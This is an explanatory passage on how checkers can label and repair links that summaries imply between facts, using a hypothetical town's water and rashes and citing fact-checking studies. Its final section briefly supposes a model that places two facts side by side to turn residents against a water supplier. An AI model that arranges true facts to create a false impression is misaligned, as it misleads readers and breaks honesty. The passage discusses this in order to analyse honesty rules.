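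A simple way to test any program that writes such lists is to add the cancelling sentence from the first section, about mid-February and the caterpillars, to the summary. The program should then drop the first two conclusions or give them much lower confidence. It should keep the third, because the added sentence has no information about the other 28 towns.

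## Deciding whether the sources support an implied link, and repairing the text

A checker who wants to test "The change of water supplier caused the increase in rashes" has to read sources A and B together. The checker looks for a passage that asserts or denies the relation, or for facts that settle it, and then gives the link one of three labels:

- supported, if the sources together establish the relation
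- contradicted, if they rule it out
- not addressed, if they do neither

Many automatic checkers use only two labels. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to detect unsupported claims. The model groups claims that contradict a document with claims that can't be verified from it. Grouping them works for stated claims, since a summary should contain neither kind. For implied links, the difference affects the repair. A passage that contradicts a link can be added to the summary as a correction, but there is no such passage for a link the sources never discuss.

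A checker also shouldn't treat a source's silence about a link as a denial of it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge model not to infer a negative relation from a missing one. It also tells the model that a figure for one year doesn't by itself refute a claim about another, and may leave the claim unresolved. If source B had given no cause for the rashes, the water link would be "not addressed", however unlikely the checker thought it was.

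### The evidence that each kind of link needs

| Kind of link | Evidence to look for | In Alder | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The dates on which both events began | The rise began in mid-February and the switch was on 1 March | Contradicted |
| Cause | An explanation from someone in a position to know | The clinic blames caterpillars | Contradicted |
| General pattern | How many cases someone examined, as well as how many fitted | 2 of 30 other towns reported a rise | Not addressed |
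| Identity | Details that single out one person, place or thing | Sources A and B concern the same town | Supported |

The date of a report can differ from the date of the event it describes, and the same instructions tell the model to distinguish when someone made a statement from when a later source recorded it.

The wording of a causal link affects whether the sources contradict it. The list of likely conclusions about Alder included the sentence that the change of supplier caused the increase "or contributed to it". Sources contradict an "or" statement only if they rule out both parts. The clinic's explanation rules out the water as the main cause, but the clinic may not have considered whether the new water made some rashes slightly worse. A careful checker would therefore split the sentence and label the first part "contradicted" and the second "not addressed". Both labels describe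 the sources, so if the clinic is wrong about the caterpillars, the claim labelled "contradicted" could still be true.

The wording of an implied pattern can affect the verdict too. The label "not addressed" fits "Rashes are increasing across the region" a little awkwardly, because source C is relevant to the claim but doesn't settle it. If the 30 towns make up most of the region, the survey contradicts the stronger sentence "Most towns in the region are seeing more rashes". A checker who doesn't know which sentence readers will infer should test both.

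A shared name doesn't establish that two sources describe the same thing. Under the instructions quoted above, a passage about a different thing with the same name is irrelevant and can neither support nor refute the claim. If source A had described another Alder in a different county, its date would not be evidence about the rashes at this clinic.

### Links that the sources do not address

Suppose a summary reads "Inspectors found cracks in Alder's bridge on Monday. The council closed it on Tuesday." The first sentence comes from an inspection report and the second from a traffic notice that gives no reason. Readers will infer that the council closed the bridge because of the cracks. They are almost certainly right, although neither source links the closure to the cracks.

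If source B had not mentioned caterpillars or when the rise began, the link between the water and the rashes would have the same label as the link between the cracks and the bridge's closure. A checker that rejects every link with this label will flag the bridge example and many other sensible inferences, while one that accepts them all will miss the suggestion that the water caused the rashes.

Stated claims raise a similar problem when they depend on common knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an article reporting that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A summary says that he was the youngest to win the Masters Tournament. A reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket will call this supported, but one who doesn't may call it invented.

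The researchers defined an intermediate category to make such judgments consistent. Let *D* be the document, *E* knowledge of the outside world, and *s* a sentence in the summary. As before, "⊨" means that the right side follows from the left.

| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | 61% |
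| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but something in *s* has no direct equivalent in *D* | 13% |
| Out-dependent | *s* doesn't follow from *D* alone, but *D* and *E* together ⊨ *s* | 9% |
| Fabricated | *s* doesn't follow even from *D* and *E* together, and *D* doesn't contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not-*s* | About 3% |

The shares come from two graduate students' labels for 2,044 sentences in 412 generated summaries. Fewer than 1% of the sentences were ambiguous, meaning that different readings deserved different labels, and a few contained no facts. One fabricated sentence credited the golfer Camilo Villegas with tying a record by scoring two holes-in-one. In the article, the record was the players' combined total of five holes-in-one that day.

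In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output, 3% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, compared with 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, so doubtful cases were more common than clear errors for that model.

The students labelled only sentences, but the definitions can also be applied to a link between sentences once it is written out. "The rise in rashes began before the switch" is implicitly supported, because it follows from the dates in sources A and B although neither source compares them. In the hypothetical second Alder, where the clinic traced the rashes to the new water, the causal link would be explicitly supported.

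The bridge example is harder to classify. General knowledge makes it very likely that the council acted because of the cracks, but doesn't prove it, since the council could have closed the bridge for a parade. The link would count as fabricated if the scheme were applied strictly, because annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every out-dependent sentence. They could find a page that explains what a green jacket means, but probably not one that explains why the council closed the bridge.

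The scheme also counts knowledge of how people use language as part of the document, so an annotator may accept a link that a single newspaper article implies. This doesn't extend to a link implied by two facts that a program has taken from separate sources.

Judging each unaddressed link by how likely it is to be true and how much harm a mistake would do is better than accepting or rejecting them all. The bridge link is very likely to be true and would do little harm if it were false. The water link is much less certain, and a resident who believed it might stop drinking safe water or accuse the supplier.

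Ding and colleagues also tested whether models could apply their labels. With the uncertain categories excluded, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 82.5%, or 83.6% when it could search the web pages the annotators had saved. With those pages, it caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. All the models they prompted with the definitions missed most of the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, usually treating the out-dependent ones as supported.

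GPT-5 was more reliable when it labelled a sentence explicitly supported. It gave more than 60% of sentences that label, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. The same approach might work for implied links, with software accepting those that a source states outright and people judging the rest.

### How well models judge relations

No study described here gave a model an explicit statement of a link implied by a summary, along with the sources behind it, and asked it to choose one of the three labels. The closest results are for ordinary claims, causal relations within a text, and relations that a summary states explicitly.

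Models do fairly well on ordinary claims. Si and colleagues compared the macro-F1 of detectors on 12 collections of claims and documents. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 out of 100, and FaithLens, which has only 8 billion parameters, scored 86.4. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Both scored 82.9 on a collection that requires several steps of reasoning, which is closer to the task of comparing dates from two sources.

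Splitting the claims into smaller ones first made almost no difference. GPT-5.2's score fell from 86.1 to 85.9 and FaithLens's rose from 86.4 to 86.6. So a program could probably give these models a written-out link without splitting it, as long as the link contains only one relation.

Causal relations appear to be harder. Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, asked 13 open models whether short texts contained a causal relation. Some texts used a causal word or phrase, such as "caused by" or "as a result", and others didn't. The relation lay either within one sentence or across several. These are the scores of the three best models, in per cent:

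| Model | Causal word, one sentence | No causal word, one sentence | Causal word, several sentences | No causal word, several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 48 | 66 | 51 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49 | 63 | 47 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41 | 60 | 41 | 29 |

All three did worst when the relation crossed a sentence boundary without a causal word, as in the Alder summary. According to the paper's abstract, models did best on explicit relations within one sentence, but in these figures they scored higher on single sentences without a causal word. This may be because the non-causal examples in the tests with causal words also contained such words, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown", so a model that relied on them would often be wrong.

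The scores need caution because some models scored below 5% on a yes-or-no question, where guessing should do much better. Many of their answers may have been missing or unusable. The human annotators found 95% of the causal relations. The differences between the columns are more informative than the overall level of the scores. None of the models was among the strongest available in 2026.

The benchmark also tests a different skill from verification. One of its examples of a causal relation is "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose." The model gets credit for inferring the cause with no other source to check. A model with a perfect score might therefore infer that Alder's water caused the rashes. But a checker still needs this skill to read the sources. Source B might explain the rashes without the word "because", in one sentence about the arrival of caterpillars and another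 about the first patients.

A checker must also notice who is making a claim. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 list what 30 short texts stated and implied, and asked 280 people to judge the results. One text was "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." The output listed the theft as a fact. A separate program, used to test whether one sentence follows from another, accepted the theft as following from the text, but people rejected it. In another example, a man expected cold weather on a trip, and the program treated the cold weather as a fact.

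These are individual examples, and the researchers don't report how often such mistakes occur, but the same kind of mistake could happen in Alder. If a local newspaper reported that residents blamed the new water, a careless checker could label the causal link "supported", even though the article would support only the claim that residents blamed the water.

The same study found that models were less likely than people to put events in order. On questions about timing, the models agreed with the majority of people 33% to 60% of the time. They answered that two events had no clear relation in about a third of cases, while the majority of people chose that answer in 7% of cases for one set of texts and never for the other.

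Whether a model should assume an order of events depends on its task. When listing what readers will infer, it should assume an order wherever readers would, but when checking that list against the sources, it should not accept an order until it finds dates. Using separate prompts or models would allow a different level of caution for each task.

*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) compares relations in summaries directly. Its software reduces each sentence in the source, a human-written summary and the generated summary to triples of subject, verb and object, such as "Alder, switch, supplier". It then calculates a score from how much the three sets of triples overlap. In a test on 800 news items, the score distinguished between BART, PEGASUS, T5 and GPT-3.5, all old models.

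The method can detect a false relation that a sentence states, but it would miss the link implied in the Alder summary, which yields no triple connecting the water with the rashes. The score also falls when a summary includes a true relation that the human writer left out, so it partly measures how closely the summary matches that writer's choices. The software also discards reporting verbs, so "Residents say the water caused the rashes" would probably become "water, cause, rash", which presents an accusation as fact.

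Checking causal claims against documents is a fairly new research topic. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found no earlier fact-checking research that used detailed causal relations between events. *IRIS* (2025), a system for finding causal relations, retrieves documents about a possible relation and accepts it if most of them support it. This is a poor test for Alder, because five websites repeating the same rumour about the water would outweigh the one clinic that had examined the patients.

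An implied causal link needs the stricter check used in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers gave models 17 medical hypotheses, 11 of which the scientific literature supports, and asked for articles and quotations as evidence. They then checked whether each article existed, contained the quotation, and supported the hypothesis. If an article didn't support the hypothesis, they recorded whether it reported only an association.

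### Scoring a whole summary

Once a checker has labelled the links, someone may want a single score for the summary. In claim expansion, Chan and colleagues propose using the share of inferred claims that a system can verify. If *n* is the number of links, and *vᵢ* is 1 for a link that the sources support and 0 for any other, then

score = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *vₙ*) / *n*.

Readers might draw ten conclusions from a longer summary of Alder's news. Nine are true and harmless, such as that the council debated the budget before voting on it. The tenth, that the water is causing rashes, is false, so the summary scores 0.9. Another summary would also score 0.9 if its only false link concerned which of two councillors spoke first.

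The score also depends on how many obvious conclusions the program lists. None of the four conclusions that readers might draw from the original Alder summary is supported, so the summary scores 0. If the program adds 16 true but trivial conclusions, the score rises to 0.8 without any change to the summary. Scores based on lists of different lengths therefore aren't comparable, and Chan and colleagues let the length vary with the computing budget. DoveScore has a similar weakness, because true descriptions can hide a misleading order of events.

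Chan and colleagues suggest giving less weight to low-confidence inferences. This is reasonable if low confidence means that few readers will draw the conclusion, but it can make a serious problem look smaller. If the model assigns 90% confidence to each of the nine harmless links and 50% to the one about the water, the weighted score is 8.1/8.6, or 0.94.

Taking the worst link's score instead would give the summary a 0, however many good links it had. But the summary with the mistake about the two councillors would also score 0. False alarms would be a serious problem too. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound links, independently of one another, it will fail a summary of 20 sound links 64% of the time.

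A third option is to estimate the harm. For each link, let *pᵢ* be the share of readers who will believe it, *qᵢ* the probability that it is true, and *hᵢ* the harm to a reader who believes it if it is false. Then

expected harm = *p*₁(1 − *q*₁)*h*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *q*₂)*h*₂ + … + *pₙ*(1 − *qₙ*)*hₙ*.

Suppose half of all readers believe the false link about the water, which has a harm of 100, and nine in ten believe the false link about the councillors, which has a harm of 1. The two summaries that both scored 0.9 then have expected harms of 50 and 0.9. Adding true links changes neither figure. The formula also covers links that the sources don't address, because *q* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose nine in ten readers believe the bridge link, which has a 95% chance of being true and a harm of 1 if false. It adds only 0.045 to the expected harm.

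These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. The harm depends on the reader, since a false belief about Alder's water matters more to a resident than to someone studying local newspapers. No one has shown that models can estimate how many readers will draw each conclusion.

Checkers may also make more mistakes on the implied links with the largest weights, as they did on the most important claims in one study. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* tested six models on 1,913 claims from generated answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, a difference that did not show in their overall scores.

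For this reason, the harm estimate is better for deciding which links a person should examine first than for certifying a summary. A publisher could then apply the worst-link rule only to links above a chosen level of harm, and hold back a summary if any of those links is contradicted, so a false alarm about the councillors would no longer block publication.

### Repairing the Alder summary

The passages that contradict a link are often the best material for repairing the text. For Alder, the repair needs the start of the rise, the clinic's explanation and the number of towns in the survey:

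> Alder switched its water supplier on 1 March [A]. Skin rash cases at its clinic have doubled to 40 a month, but the rise began in mid-February and the clinic blames caterpillars [B]. Only 2 of 30 other towns, Birch and Cedar, report a rise [C].

Every new statement has a source and can pass an ordinary claim check. The summary grows from 30 words to 43. Several other repairs add fewer words, but some leave false links in place.

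| Repair | Words | Effect on the false links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | All remain |
| Put the three sentences under the headings "Water", "Health" and "Region" | 33 | May weaken them slightly |
| Add "The cause is not yet certain" | 36 | Weakens the causal link but leaves the order and the regional pattern |
| Delete the sentence about the water | 22 | Removes the order and the cause but leaves the regional pattern |
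| Add the dates, the explanation and "2 of 30 towns" | 43 | Corrects the order and the cause, and shows how few towns had a rise |

Separating the statements needs no further evidence, and it might be the only option for a link that the sources don't address. But readers who see all three headings on one page may still connect the water with the rashes. In the experiment by Rohde and colleagues, making two facts sound more like items on a list only slightly weakened the causal reading, though none of the studies described here tested headings or bullet points.

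A general warning is short, but a program could add it to any summary, and readers may learn to ignore it. In this case it also leaves out useful information, because the clinic has named a cause. When the sources contain nothing more specific, the summary can say that neither gives a cause, provided the checker has read both in full.

Deleting the sentence about the water is the best repair if the reader asked only about rashes. It would be a mistake in a digest of the town's news, where the change of supplier matters for other reasons, such as bills.

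The cost in length can also disappear if the summary gives up less important details:

> Rash cases at Alder's clinic doubled from January to March, and the clinic blames caterpillars [B]. Only 2 of 30 other towns report a rise [C]. Alder switched its water supplier on 1 March [A].

This version has 30 words, the same as the original. It omits the monthly count, the names of the two towns and the date when the rise began. It relies mainly on the explicit cause to prevent the false implication. It also mentions the change of supplier last, so readers have less reason to assume that the change started the rise. Readers who need to know exactly when the rise began should still get the longer version.

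Repairs can create new implied links. The 43-word version mentions caterpillars just before Birch and Cedar, so some readers may assume that caterpillars caused the rashes there too. None of the three sources explains those cases. In the 30-word version, a reader might think that the town changed its supplier because of the rashes. Both links seem weaker and less harmful than the original suspicion about the water, but a program that repairs summaries should list and check the links again after each rewrite. It also needs a stopping rule, because each added sentence can imply new links with the sentences next to it.

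### What the companies' rules cover

Developers could also train models to avoid creating false impressions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says in its introduction that Claude should be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. These are the broadest statements of each company's aims, and both documents also give more detailed guidance on honesty.

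A ban on deception clearly covers a model that puts the fact about the water next to the fact about the rashes to turn residents against the supplier. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that chose the two facts only because both were recent, since many people would say that deception requires an intention to mislead. OpenAI's aim of minimising harm may fit that case better. As Newsroom America describes it, this aim includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. One such consequence is that readers will connect the two sentences, even if the model did not intend to mislead them.
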